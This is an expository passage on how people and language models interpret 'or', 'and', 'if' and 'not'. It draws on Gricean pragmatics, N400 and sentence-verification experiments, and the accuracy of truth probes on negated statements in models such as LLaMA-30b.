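Sometimes the situation supplies the missing assumption. When someone says that the prize is in the attic or the garden, we know that one prize can't be in both places. The locations of Paris and Tokyo aren't connected in this way, so a speaker who was unsure about each clause would have no basis for ruling out that both are true. On Grice's account, then, "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Japan" should suggest "not both" only weakly, if at all.

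Adding "or both" cancels the inference to "not both". "Mary invited John or Bill or both" explicitly includes the possibility that she invited both, so the speaker can't have ruled it out. If "not both" were part of the meaning of "or", this addition should sound like a contradiction. The sentence still suggests that the speaker doesn't know which possibility is true, but a speaker can cancel that suggestion too: "The prize is in the attic or the garden. I know which, but I'm not telling you."

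Grice argued against a second, exclusive meaning of "or" by putting the word under a negation. If "or" could mean "one but not both", it should be possible to say "Mary didn't invite John or Bill. She invited both." This sounds very odd, because people take the first sentence to mean that she invited neither.

### When the grammar does the strengthening

Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector gave a different explanation in *Scalar Implicature as a Grammatical Phenomenon* (2012). On their account, a sentence can contain a silent operator, similar to "only", that denies the stronger alternatives to what the sentence says. Applied to "A or B", it produces

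$$(A\vee B)\wedge\neg(A\wedge B).$$

The operator doesn't also deny A and B individually, because denying both would contradict the sentence. Since the operator is optional, the sentence has both an inclusive and an exclusive reading, even though the word "or" has only its inclusive meaning.

One of the main arguments for this account comes from the phrase "or both". People generally avoid joining clauses with "or" when one entails the other, as in "Mary lives in Paris or she lives in France." Yet "A or B or both" sounds natural, even though "both" entails an inclusive "A or B". The silent operator would explain this by making "A or B" mean "exactly one", which "both" does not entail. The strengthening would then have to happen inside the sentence, before the rest of it is interpreted, whereas Grice's reasoning starts from a complete remark.

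Fox also uses game shows to argue that the inference "not both" need not come from Quantity. A host who says that the money is in box 3 or box 5 obviously knows where it is, and the contestants don't expect the host to tell them everything. Quantity should therefore support no inferences, and contestants indeed don't infer that the host is ignorant. According to Fox, they can still infer "not both". This argument seems less persuasive, since contestants may already expect only one prize.

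Defenders of the grammatical account usually answer Grice's argument from negation by saying that people prefer to use the operator where it makes the whole sentence stronger. Under "not" it would make the sentence weaker, because denying that exactly one of two statements is true leaves open that both are.

The French construction *soit … soit* ("either … or") appears to make an exclusive reading compulsory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Spector compared two ways to say that Marie will go to the movies on Monday or Tuesday. Someone can reply, "Absolutely! She will even go both days," after a plain *ou* ("or"), but the same reply is odd after *soit … soit*. The English "either" in Marks and Tegmark's sentences doesn't force an exclusive reading, since "Nobody ate either rice or beans" means that nobody ate rice and nobody ate beans.

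The accounts give different labels to an "or" statement only when both clauses are true:

| Account | "A or B" | "A or B or both" |
|---|---|---|
| Gricean | True, but possibly misleading | True |
| Grammatical, without the operator | True | True |
| Grammatical, with the operator | False | True |

The standard label for an "or" statement with two true clauses is correct on the Gricean account. On the grammatical account, it is correct for only one of the sentence's two readings, and the written sentence doesn't show which one applies. Both clauses are true in 8.6% of the statements in Marks and Tegmark's "or" set, so the exclusive reading would change about one label in twelve. Adding "or both" to the statement makes the label correct on every account.

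With three clauses, the exclusive reading also stops matching the logician's exclusive-or. Two chained exclusive-ors give "true" whenever an odd number of clauses are true, including when all three are. But French speakers would not accept the sentence with *soit* before Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday if Marie went on all three days. Under an exclusive reading, longer statements should therefore be labelled true only when exactly one clause is true.

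### Order and connection in "and"

"And" is already the stronger word on its scale, so it carries no suggestion comparable to "not both", but it can suggest the order of events. Sider, in *Grice on Implicature*, contrasts "He got drunk and drove home" with "He drove home and got drunk". The two sentences have the same truth value under the truth table for "and", but they suggest different orders of events. Grice's account can attribute this difference to the maxim "be orderly", since an orderly speaker tells events in the order they happened. A speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "though not in that order".

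"And" can also suggest a connection. "She took the medicine and felt better" suggests that the medicine worked, presumably because the second clause would otherwise be less relevant to the first.

The order in which a speaker mentions events sometimes seems to affect what the sentence means, as well as what the speaker suggests. A person can accept "If he got drunk and drove home, he broke the law" and reject "If he drove home and got drunk, he broke the law". If order were only an implicature of a complete remark, the two "if" clauses would have the same meaning, and it would be hard to explain why a person would accept one sentence and reject the other. "Or both" poses a similar problem for Grice, because there too the extra meaning appears inside a larger sentence.

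"And" can suggest that one event preceded or caused another. This causes little trouble for conjunctions about where cities are, since locations have no order in time and don't cause each other. Conjunctions of historical facts need more care. In "The Western Roman Empire fell and Augustus became emperor", both clauses are true, but the sentence suggests that the empire fell first. Augustus actually became emperor about five hundred years before the fall, so some readers would call the sentence false.

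### No agreed truth table for "if"

In logic textbooks, "If A, B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Philosophers call this the material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conditionals explains why "if" must follow this rule if only the truth values of the clauses matter. "If it's a square, it has four sides", said of an unseen shape, is true whatever the shape is. Both clauses are true if the shape is a square, only the second is true if it is a non-square rectangle, and both are false if it is a triangle. Any other conditional whose clauses have one of these three combinations of truth values must then be true as well.

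The material conditional also fits some ordinary reasoning. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and we know only that at least one is red. We can conclude that if x isn't red, y is. This conclusion is equivalent to what we already know when "if" is read as the material conditional.

The problem is that a material conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. For example, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" is true on this reading when nobody touches the wire, even if the wire is dead. Grice defended the material conditional by arguing that such statements are true but misleading, like the one about the pub and the library.

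The encyclopedia entry argues that this defense works for "or" but not for "if", because the problem with "if" affects what people believe as well as what they say. Someone who is sure that John is in the pub can't consistently disbelieve that he is in the pub or the library. But someone who expects the Republicans to lose an election can reasonably disbelieve "If the Republicans win, they will double income tax". The material account makes this person inconsistent, since a Republican defeat would make the conditional true. The objection is strong, but the material account still has defenders, including Rieger (2013), in *Conditionals are material*.

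Stalnaker (1968) proposed a different test, by which "If A, B" is true if B is true in the possible situation where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. The statement about the wire is then true if the wire is live and false if it is dead, even if nobody ever touches it. When A is actually true, the test uses the actual situation, so the result matches the textbook table.

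Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, evaluated inferences with "if" by whether they are justified, without relying on the truth of the conditionals. In the theory he developed from this, a person's confidence in "If A, B" should equal the conditional probability of B given A:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\wedge B)}{P(A)},\qquad P(A)>0.$$

The calculation excludes cases in which A is false. This makes a large difference in an example from the encyclopedia. Someone is about to draw one of 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if the straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm? Only one of the ten straws over 10 cm is under 15 cm, so Adams's answer is 10%, which seems intuitively right. The material conditional is false only for the nine longest straws, so its probability is 91%. Stalnaker's test appears to give 91% as well, because the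 smallest change that puts a 10 cm straw over 10 cm makes it 11 cm.

In 1976 David Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no statement's probability of being true always equals the conditional probability. So if Adams was right that our confidence in a conditional matches the conditional probability, a conditional isn't an ordinary statement with a truth value, and it's a mistake to label it true or false. Edgington (1986) defended this conclusion. *Indicative conditionals* (Cantwell, 2006) took a middle position, in which a conditional has a truth value only when its "if" clause is true.

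| "If" clause | Main clause | Material | Stalnaker | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | depends on the nearest situation | no truth value |
| false | false | true | depends on the nearest situation | no truth value |

"If Paris is in Australia, Tokyo is in Peru" belongs in the last row. It is true on the material account and has no truth value on Cantwell's. It is presumably false on Stalnaker's, because moving Paris to Australia would leave Tokyo where it is. For someone certain that Paris isn't in Australia, Adams's formula would divide by zero.

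A researcher could avoid the dispute by using only true "if" clauses. Some philosophers would still require a connection between two true clauses, but most accounts would give the same labels. However, when A is true, "If A, B" has the same truth value as B, so a probe could get every label right from the truth of B alone. Such a test would show very little about how the model handles "if".

### How much a "not" covers

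The truth table for "not" is uncontroversial, but it applies only once a reader has decided which part of the sentence the "not" covers. Linguists call this part its scope. With two clauses, scope separates "not both" from "neither":

| | Both clauses true | One true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not both: not (A and B) | false | true | true |
| Neither: not (A or B) | false | false | true |

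The two differ only in mixed cases, where one clause is true and the other false. These cases also distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that counts plausible clauses, so their wording matters. "It is not the case that Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Peru" is true if the negation covers both clauses. If it covers only the first, the sentence means that Paris isn't in France and that Tokyo is in Peru, which is false. "It is not the case both that …" removes the ambiguity.

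Sentences that combine "not" with "or" cause a problem for translated datasets. English speakers usually take "We didn't close the door or the window" to mean that both are open. The sentence can also mean that one of them is open and the speaker isn't sure which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many speakers of Hungarian, Russian, Italian and French accept only the second meaning for the corresponding sentence in their language. If only one of the two is open, a literal translation can turn a false statement into a true one.

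"Not both" can also convey more than its literal meaning. Horn includes "not all, few, none" among his scales. By the same reasoning as for "or", someone who says "They aren't both at home" suggests that one of them is, since otherwise "neither" would have been more informative. Without the word "both", a denial can instead suggest "neither", an observation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) traces to Aristotle. If someone asks whether Coriscus and Callias are at home, "no" suggests that neither is, because the asker seems to assume that they are either both in or both out.

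### Denying a claim and asserting its opposite

A man may be neither happy nor unhappy, so denying that he is happy is not the same as calling him unhappy. "Happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, which can't both be true of him but can both be false. "He is happy" and "He is not happy" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true.

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are contradictories, which means that exactly one of them is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" are only contraries, since both would be false if Paris were in Spain. The losses in contrast-consistent search are designed for pairs in which exactly one statement is true. A statement and its negation meet this condition, but a pair that names two wrong countries does not. Opposites such as "larger than" and "smaller than" also meet it, provided that the two numbers compared are different.

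People often deny a statement to convey its contrary. "I don't like him" usually means that the speaker dislikes him, and "I don't think it will rain" usually means that the speaker thinks it will stay dry. According to the encyclopedia, the hearer of the second sentence assumes that the speaker has an opinion about whether it will rain. Since the speaker denies believing that it will, the hearer infers that the speaker believes it won't. Someone with no opinion could also say the sentence truthfully, but it would mislead the hearer. Sentences with vague words or reports of belief are therefore poor tests of negation, and sentences that state precise facts about places or numbers are better.

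Even a precise negation can lack an agreed label if its subject doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell thought "The king of France is not bald" was ambiguous, being false if it means that there is a king of France who isn't bald, and true if it means only that no bald king of France exists. P. F. Strawson thought the sentence presupposes that there is a king, so that without one it is neither true nor false. The same question arises for a test sentence of the form "X is not in France" when X is an invented city.

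### Why negations are usually about something plausible

A negative sentence normally responds to a claim that someone has made or might believe, whereas an affirmative one can introduce a new topic. The linguist Talmy Givón's example is "My wife is not pregnant", which is a strange thing to say to someone who had no reason to think she was. In experiments going back to the psychologist Peter Wason's work in 1965, people found negations easier to process when the denied claim was at least plausible. "The whale is not a fish" corrects a mistake that people make. "The whale is not a bird" is just as true, but people are unlikely to think that a whale is a bird.

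One reason is that negations tend to carry little information. For someone who doesn't know which of 200 countries Paris is in, "Paris is in France" rules out 199 of them, while "Paris is not in Australia" rules out only one. By Quantity, a speaker should choose the affirmative sentence unless they have a particular reason to mention Australia.

This expectation is about when people use negations and has no effect on whether the negations are true. It also has exceptions, such as "If the train is not late, we'll be home by ten", where the speaker isn't denying anything.

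A negation is natural when the claim it denies is plausible. In datasets that pair cities with countries, the most plausible claims are the true ones, so the most natural negations are false. "Paris is not in France" is false but more natural than the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia", because nobody believes that Paris is in Australia. This may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark found that "France" was Llama-2-70B's most likely ending for the negated sentence about Paris, although the association between the two names could explain it without pragmatics. Negations of common mistakes, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", are both true and natural.

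## How people and language models judge such sentences

People judge negated sentences more slowly than affirmative ones and make more mistakes. *Disentangling inhibition and prediction in negation processing* (Haase, 2024) lists this among the recurring findings of 60 years of research. Another finding it lists, more directly relevant to truth probes, is that people accept true affirmative sentences faster than they reject false ones. With negated sentences the order often reverses, so that people reject "A sparrow is not a bird" faster than they accept "A sparrow is not a vehicle".

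A probe along the polarity-sensitive direction groups sentences in the same way, with "A sparrow is a bird" and "A sparrow is not a bird" on one side and the two sentences about vehicles on the other. Psychologists have tried to find out whether people's responses follow the truth of the underlying claim or only the association between its words, and have had some of the same difficulties as researchers who study probes.

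### Comparing a sentence with a picture

In four experiments published in 1972, Herbert Clark and William Chase showed people a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus" next to a picture of the two symbols and asked whether the sentence was true. Stars aren't especially associated with being above plus signs, so word association can't explain the results.

Clark and Chase proposed that people translate the sentence and the picture into the same abstract format and then compare them piece by piece. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, describe the comparison as an answer that starts at "true" and flips at every mismatch. For a picture with the star above the plus, it works like this:

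| Sentence | Order of symbols differs | Contains "not" | Flips | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | no | no | 0 | true |
| The plus is above the star | yes | no | 1 | false |
| The star is not above the plus | no | yes | 1 | false |
| The plus is not above the star | yes | yes | 2 | true |

The answer is "true" when the number of flips is even. This is the exclusive-or that a weighted sum can't compute, computed here in two successive steps. If each flip takes time $f$ and handling the "not" adds $n$, true affirmative sentences take $t$, false affirmative ones $t+f$, false negated ones $t+n+f$ and true negated ones $t+n+2f$. True sentences are therefore faster than false ones by $f$ when affirmative and slower by $f$ when negated.

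Critics objected in the 1970s that this describes what people do with a sentence after understanding it, and leaves out how they understand it. But Rück and colleagues mention a later experiment in which people only had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the objects in the picture. The sentence's truth didn't matter for this task, but response times still showed the interaction between truth and negation.

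Not everyone uses the two-step method. In *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships* (1978), MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews gave 70 students a version of the task and timed how long they took to read the sentence and, separately, to judge the picture. The students fell into two groups. In a 1980 follow-up, some people took longer to read the negated sentences, then judged the picture equally fast whether or not the sentence contained "not". They had apparently used the reading time to turn "The star isn't above the plus" into "The plus is above the star". Barbara Tversky found the same pattern in 1975 when she showed the sentence five seconds before the picture.

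This shortcut works only when the negation leaves one possibility. "Paris is not in Australia" leaves almost 200 countries, so readers can't replace it with a single affirmative sentence. They can replace a negated "larger than" statement with a "smaller than" one when the two numbers differ. If the two-step account is right, people should find the negated city sentences harder than the negated number sentences, and a dataset that contains both kinds combines different tasks.

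### Brain responses that ignore "not"

Response times include everything a person does between seeing a sentence and pressing a button, but electrodes on the scalp can pick up earlier stages. About 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word, the voltage dips, and the dip is deeper when the word is unexpected. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered this dip, called the N400, in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks."

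According to Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, the size of the N400 rises with a word's surprisal,

$$S(w)=-\log P(w\mid \text{preceding words}).$$

The N400 reflects how expected a word is in its context, which a language model's next-token probabilities also measure. It is therefore closer to a measure of text probability than to a judgment of whether the sentence is true.

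Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, used it to study negation. They showed people the parts of simple sentences one after another and asked whether each sentence was true. The final word either matched the subject or didn't:

| Sentence | True? | Do the words match? | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | yes | yes | smaller |
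| A sparrow is a vehicle | no | no | larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | no | yes | smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | yes | no | larger |

The difference appeared between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last word. In all four cases it depended on whether the words matched, so in the negated sentences it was the opposite of what truth would require. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people understand the claim "A sparrow is a vehicle" before they deal with the "not". Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the brain reacts to "sparrow" and "vehicle" as an odd pair of words without forming any claim. The two explanations lead to the same prediction for every sentence in the table. Similarly, in most probing datasets, the truth of the underlying claim coincides with the association between city and country.

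*Dogs Cannot Bark* (2011) notes that participants also had less than a second to judge each sentence, which may have encouraged them to rely on whether the words matched.

Later researchers tried to reduce the role of association. Haase and colleagues compared "George Clooney is an actor" with "George Clooney is a singer", along with their negations, so that the true and false endings were always similar professions. The N400 was larger for false affirmative sentences than for true ones. For negated sentences, it was larger for true ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using closely related words thus seems to have weakened the reversal without making the N400 consistently larger for false sentences.

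Rück and colleagues removed learned associations by asking 50 people to judge sentences such as "The circle is not white" about pairs of colored shapes. Participants accepted true affirmative sentences faster than they rejected false ones, but there was no clear difference in speed between true and false negated sentences. Long-term associations between words therefore can't fully explain the pattern in response times.

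The difficulty of guessing how a negated sentence will end does not fully explain the problem. In some displays, the figures differed in shape and only one other feature. For example, when people saw a blue circle and a red square, they could guess that "The circle is not" would end in "red". In a separate test, people gave the expected word in 83.5% of completions for such displays. Even then, true negated sentences had no clear speed advantage over false ones.

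### When the negation is natural

"A sparrow is not a vehicle" sounds strange because nobody thinks sparrows are vehicles. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected this strangeness had caused the earlier results. They wrote 320 sets of four sentences, varying truth and negation, and asked 30 students to rate how true and how natural each sentence was. They kept the 120 sets with the most natural true negations and the 120 with the least natural. The table gives an example from each group of negated sentences, with the group's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

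| Example | Rated truth | Rated naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous | 4.52 | 3.90 |
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous | 4.77 | 1.93 |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very safe | 1.25 | 1.26 |

The true sentences in both groups were about equally true, but one group was much more natural. Raters scored the false sentences as unnatural partly because they were instructed to. A different set of students then read the sentences word by word, without having to judge whether they were true, while the researchers recorded their brain responses. The analysis included 24 people.

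In the natural group, false endings produced a larger N400 than true ones, by about the same amount with and without "not". In the unnatural group, false endings produced a larger N400 only in affirmative sentences, and true and false negated sentences didn't differ reliably. The unnatural negations therefore didn't show the full reversal that Fischler and colleagues had found, perhaps because "bulletproof vests" and "dangerous" are less mismatched than "sparrow" and "vehicle".

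Nieuwland and Kuperberg concluded that readers can use a "not" immediately when it serves a purpose. This seems right, but the N400 could still be measuring expectation rather than truth. After "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very", a reader who has taken in the "not" will expect "dangerous", which is also the true ending. In a 2016 follow-up, Nieuwland varied how predictable the final words were. Truth had the same effect on affirmative and negated sentences when the words were highly predictable, but the usual interaction between truth and negation returned when they weren't. Both results make sense if the N400 tracks expectation throughout and a natural context makes the true ending the expected one.

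Researchers who test probes must also choose between natural and odd negations. Natural negations, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", are fairer to the model because they resemble the ones people write. But if their true endings are also the expected ones, a probe that tracks text probability can pass the test. Odd negations separate truth from expectation better, but almost nobody has a reason to use them.

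### Later experiments on negation

Later studies disagree about whether the N400 reflects a "not" that serves a purpose. Palaz, Rhodes and Hestvik (2020), in *Informative use of "not" is N400‐blind*, had people guess the meanings of invented words. *Informative Use of Negation*, a web page about the study, explains that "A crilge is not a fish" helps someone who has just guessed that a crilge is a fish. The N400 to simple statements such as "A hammer is not a bird" still did not reflect the negation. However, the same page lists studies from 2010 and 2017 that agree with the 2008 result, in which the N400 did reflect a "not" that was natural in its context.

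Schlesewsky, Jano and colleagues tested an even more predictable case in *When no doesn't mean no* (2024). The only correct ending to "The opposite of black is" is "white", which is wrong after "The opposite of black is not". Forty Australian English speakers read both kinds of sentence, and their brain responses to the two were indistinguishable. "White" produced the response to an expected word even after "not", and unrelated endings such as "nice" produced a larger N400 than related ones such as "yellow".

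Putting the negation first doesn't seem to make it take effect any earlier for people either. Haase and colleagues describe experiments by Dudschig and others on sentences about stripy zebras, ladybirds and thoughts. One version placed "not" inside the sentence, and another began with "It is not true that", which gave readers several more words to take the negation into account. The negation didn't affect the N400 in either version. Probing datasets often use the same kind of opening to make the scope of a negation clear.

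Extra time does help people process negation if it comes before the measurement. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* (2008), Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues showed people a sentence and then a picture. When the picture came 250 milliseconds after the sentence, the N400 depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the object in the picture's foreground, whether or not the sentence was negated. With a delay of 1,500 milliseconds, the N400 also depended on negation and on whether the sentence was true.

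Haase and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people who had to judge the sentences showed a late response to false ones. The response appeared 500 to 800 milliseconds after the final word of affirmative sentences, but not until 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after that of negated ones. People who didn't have to judge the sentences showed no such response.

Most of this evidence suggests that readers respond first to which words go together and only later to "not". The studies in which the N400 did reflect a natural "not" are the main reason to doubt that this order is fixed. Researchers disagree about what the N400 measures, so when it doesn't reflect a "not", that is weak evidence that the reader hasn't understood the word yet.

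### Time and effort in reading "some" and "or"

Experiments on implicature test whether people treat what a speaker suggests as part of the sentence's literal meaning. A convenient test sentence is "Some elephants are mammals", which is true if "some" means "some and possibly all" and false if it means "some but not all".

Bott and Noveck's *Some utterances are underinformative* (2004) reports four experiments with such sentences. In the first, the researchers told people which meaning to use, and people were slower and less accurate when they had to apply "some but not all". The second experiment used the same response key for both correct answers, in case people are just slower to say "false", and the result held. In the third, people chose their own reading, and those who rejected the sentences took longer than those who accepted them. The fourth limited the time for an answer, and people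 rejected the sentences more often when they had longer to respond.

These results count against the idea that people automatically read "some" as "some but not all" and then cancel the inference where it doesn't fit. However, people could answer slowly even if the inference itself is fast. Checking that every elephant is a mammal may be harder than finding one that is, in which case careful people would take longer to answer.

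Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, addressed this by making people respond at set times after reading the sentence. They then fitted a curve to the accuracy of the answers:

$$d'(t)=\lambda\big(1-e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\big)\quad\text{for } t>\delta,$$

and 0 before that. Here $d'$ measures how well people distinguish the sentences they should accept from those they should reject. The parameter $\delta$ is the moment at which their answers become better than guessing, $\beta$ is how quickly they improve after that, and $\lambda$ is the accuracy they reach with plenty of time. A sentence that is merely harder to verify should have a lower $\lambda$, while one that takes an extra processing step should have a later $\delta$ or a lower $\beta$.

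People took longer to judge sentences when they interpreted "some" as implying "not all", and differences in final accuracy couldn't explain the extra time. To check whether the more complex meaning caused the delay, the researchers also compared "some" with "only some", which states "not all" explicitly. The extra time seemed to come from deriving the implicature.

Not every study has found this delay. Bott and Noveck tested French speakers, but Bott and colleagues mention a 2004 study in English that used similar sentences and found no slower responses for the "not all" reading. Responses also vary between people. Nieuwland, Ditman and Kuperberg (2010), in *On the incrementality of pragmatic processing*, recorded brain responses to sentences such as "Some people have lungs", which is true but less informative than "All people have lungs". In their first experiment, only people who scored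 well on a questionnaire about communication skills showed a larger N400 for these sentences than for informative ones such as "Some people have pets".

The rate at which people read "or" exclusively varies. *Making disjunctions exclusive* (2008) reports three experiments designed to encourage people to think harder about an "or" sentence. People had to wait three seconds before answering, saw the word printed as "OR", or heard it stressed in speech. All three changes led to more exclusive readings.

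Whether people read "or" as excluding "both" also depends on the content. "John has an MD or a PhD" invites this exclusive reading more than "An applicant should have a degree in engineering or five years of programming experience", which plainly allows an applicant to have both. Reasoning experiments with arbitrary clauses have found little evidence of the exclusive reading. This fits the Gricean prediction that "or" statements about two unrelated cities suggest "not both" only weakly, so most people would probably accept them when both clauses are true. Adding "either" could make people less likely to accept them, since experiments in several languages suggest that people read two-part forms such as "either … or" exclusively more often than a plain "or".

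### When a conjunction seems more likely than its parts

A conjunction can't be more probable than one of its clauses:

$$P(A\wedge B)\le P(A).$$

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge a compound statement more probable than one of its parts. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

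The description makes Linda sound like a feminist and not much like a bank teller. Adding the plausible clause apparently made the conjunction seem more plausible. If people gave "bank teller" a score of 0.1 and "feminist" a score of 0.9 and then averaged them, "bank teller and feminist" would get 0.5. A probe that averaged the plausibility of clauses would make the same mistake and score "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" higher than "Dortmund is in Spain", although both are false.

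Many critics replied that people had understood the options differently. Next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", the shorter option can suggest that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. This is an ordinary implicature, because a speaker who thought she might be both could have made that clear. If $T$ stands for "bank teller" and $F$ for "feminist", people would then be comparing $P(T\wedge F)$ with $P(T\wedge\neg F)$. They could rank the first higher without breaking any rule of probability, since it is larger whenever Linda, if she is a bank teller, is more likely than not to be a feminist.

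Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated this reply. They changed the shorter option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of people still rated the conjunction as more probable. The implicature therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that the word "probable" causes many of the remaining errors. In ordinary speech it can mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence", and under those meanings the description of Linda is relevant, though the mathematical answer doesn't depend on it. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors on a different problem when they asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. Asking a language model whether a conjunction is "likely" or "plausible" risks the same confusion, so a test of truth should ask whether the conjunction is true.

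### What language models answer

In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Allyson Ettinger tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, on sentences adapted from the human experiments by Fischler and by Nieuwland and Kuperberg. The test was whether BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. On the simple sentences based on Fischler's, it did so for every affirmative version and none of the negated ones. After "A robin is not a", it still gave "bird" a higher probability than the true ending. It did much better on the natural negations from Nieuwland and Kuperberg's 2008 study than on the unnatural ones.

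Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a larger collection of facts. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, they found that models of this generation hardly distinguished "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" and completed both with "fly". The models were also easy to distract. Putting "Talk?" before "Birds can" could lead them to answer "talk".

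These results closely resemble the N400 findings because both experiments measure how expected a word is, not whether the sentence is judged true. Fischler's participants could press the "true" button for a sentence whose last word had produced a large N400. Likewise, a model can predict "bird" after "A robin is not a" because of what people tend to write, and still represent the completed sentence as false. Such word-prediction tests are now mainly of historical interest. They can't show how a current assistant would answer if asked directly whether a sentence is true.

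As with Laubrock's base models, newer models may answer poorly about negated statements because of how they use the prompt, even when they have handled the negation.

Paloma Jeretic and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, tested a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model reliably treated "not all" as following from "some", although its training data contained very few examples of such inferences. A logician would say that "not all" doesn't follow, because the inference is only an implicature. The result doesn't show that the model would also infer "not both" from "or", since "some" and "or" appear in very different contexts.

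In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, the Linda problem and other classic tasks. GPT-3 also chose the feminist bank teller. But the problem is famous, and the model could have learned the typical answer from texts about the experiment. A later model could also avoid the error because the problem appeared in its training data, so versions with new names and descriptions are a better test.

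Conditionals caused more varied mistakes. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang (2024) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises containing "if", "might" and "must". All of the models made some basic errors, though fewer when they reasoned step by step. Some answers were inconsistent with each other, which is a problem whichever theory of "if" is correct. Models have improved much since then, so the error rates are out of date. The method is still useful because it tests how models judge the validity of inferences, which doesn't require assigning a disputed truth value to each conditional.

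### What a comparison with people can support

Two people can judge a negated sentence about a picture of a star and a plus by different methods and give the same answer. One judges the affirmative claim and reverses the answer, while the other turns the negated sentence into an affirmative one before looking at the picture. Researchers could tell the methods apart only by timing the reading and the judgment separately. A language model that answers as people do could be using either method or neither.

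The probes of Poulis and colleagues transferred to negated statements only from the middle layers on, and the effect of "not" also seems to come late in the human recordings. This resemblance is only weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism beyond the order of steps, because we'd expect the same order in any system that works out the truth of "not A" from the truth of A.

Human judgments can help interpret a probe's errors on "or", because some people take "or" to mean "not both". Suppose a probe gives a low score to "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Japan". The score might reflect this exclusive reading, but only if the model also interprets "or" that way. A researcher can test this by asking the model whether the sentence is true, then adding "or both" and asking again. If the model accepts both versions, an exclusive reading is a less likely explanation for the low score.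 If it rejects only the first, the probe may be tracking the model's interpretation correctly, and the truth-table label would be the wrong standard for judging the probe.

The exclusive reading also predicts that "or" statements with two true clauses will score below those with one true clause and one false one, whereas the clause-counting shortcut ranks them highest. A probe that scores them lower can't simply be adding up plausible clauses, even though it will be less accurate against the standard labels.

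## Probe experiments on negated statements

Probes that are almost perfect on affirmative statements often fail on the same statements with "not" added, and some do worse than guessing. Researchers have blamed the probes, the training data and the language models. Later experiments showed that the result also depends on which layer the probe reads.

### The first tests with "not"

The dispute began in June 2023 with a paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, which later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA-30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They used the activation at the last word instead of the full stop because the choice had made little difference in initial tests. For each test topic and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the best. Accuracy on affirmative statements ranged from 69%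 to 97% across topics and layers.

They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy.

| Test statements | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | Other affirmative topics | 81% | 82% | 83% |
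| Facts, negated | Other affirmative topics | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Facts, negated | All affirmative topics and negated companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies, affirmative | Other affirmative topics | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | Other affirmative topics | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated | All affirmative topics and negated facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

At layer 52, the probes were 81% accurate on affirmative facts but only 37% accurate on negated ones. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the affirmative version right, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 19%. The probes were therefore only partly inverted. Reversing all their answers on negated facts would have given 63% accuracy, still well below their accuracy on affirmative facts.

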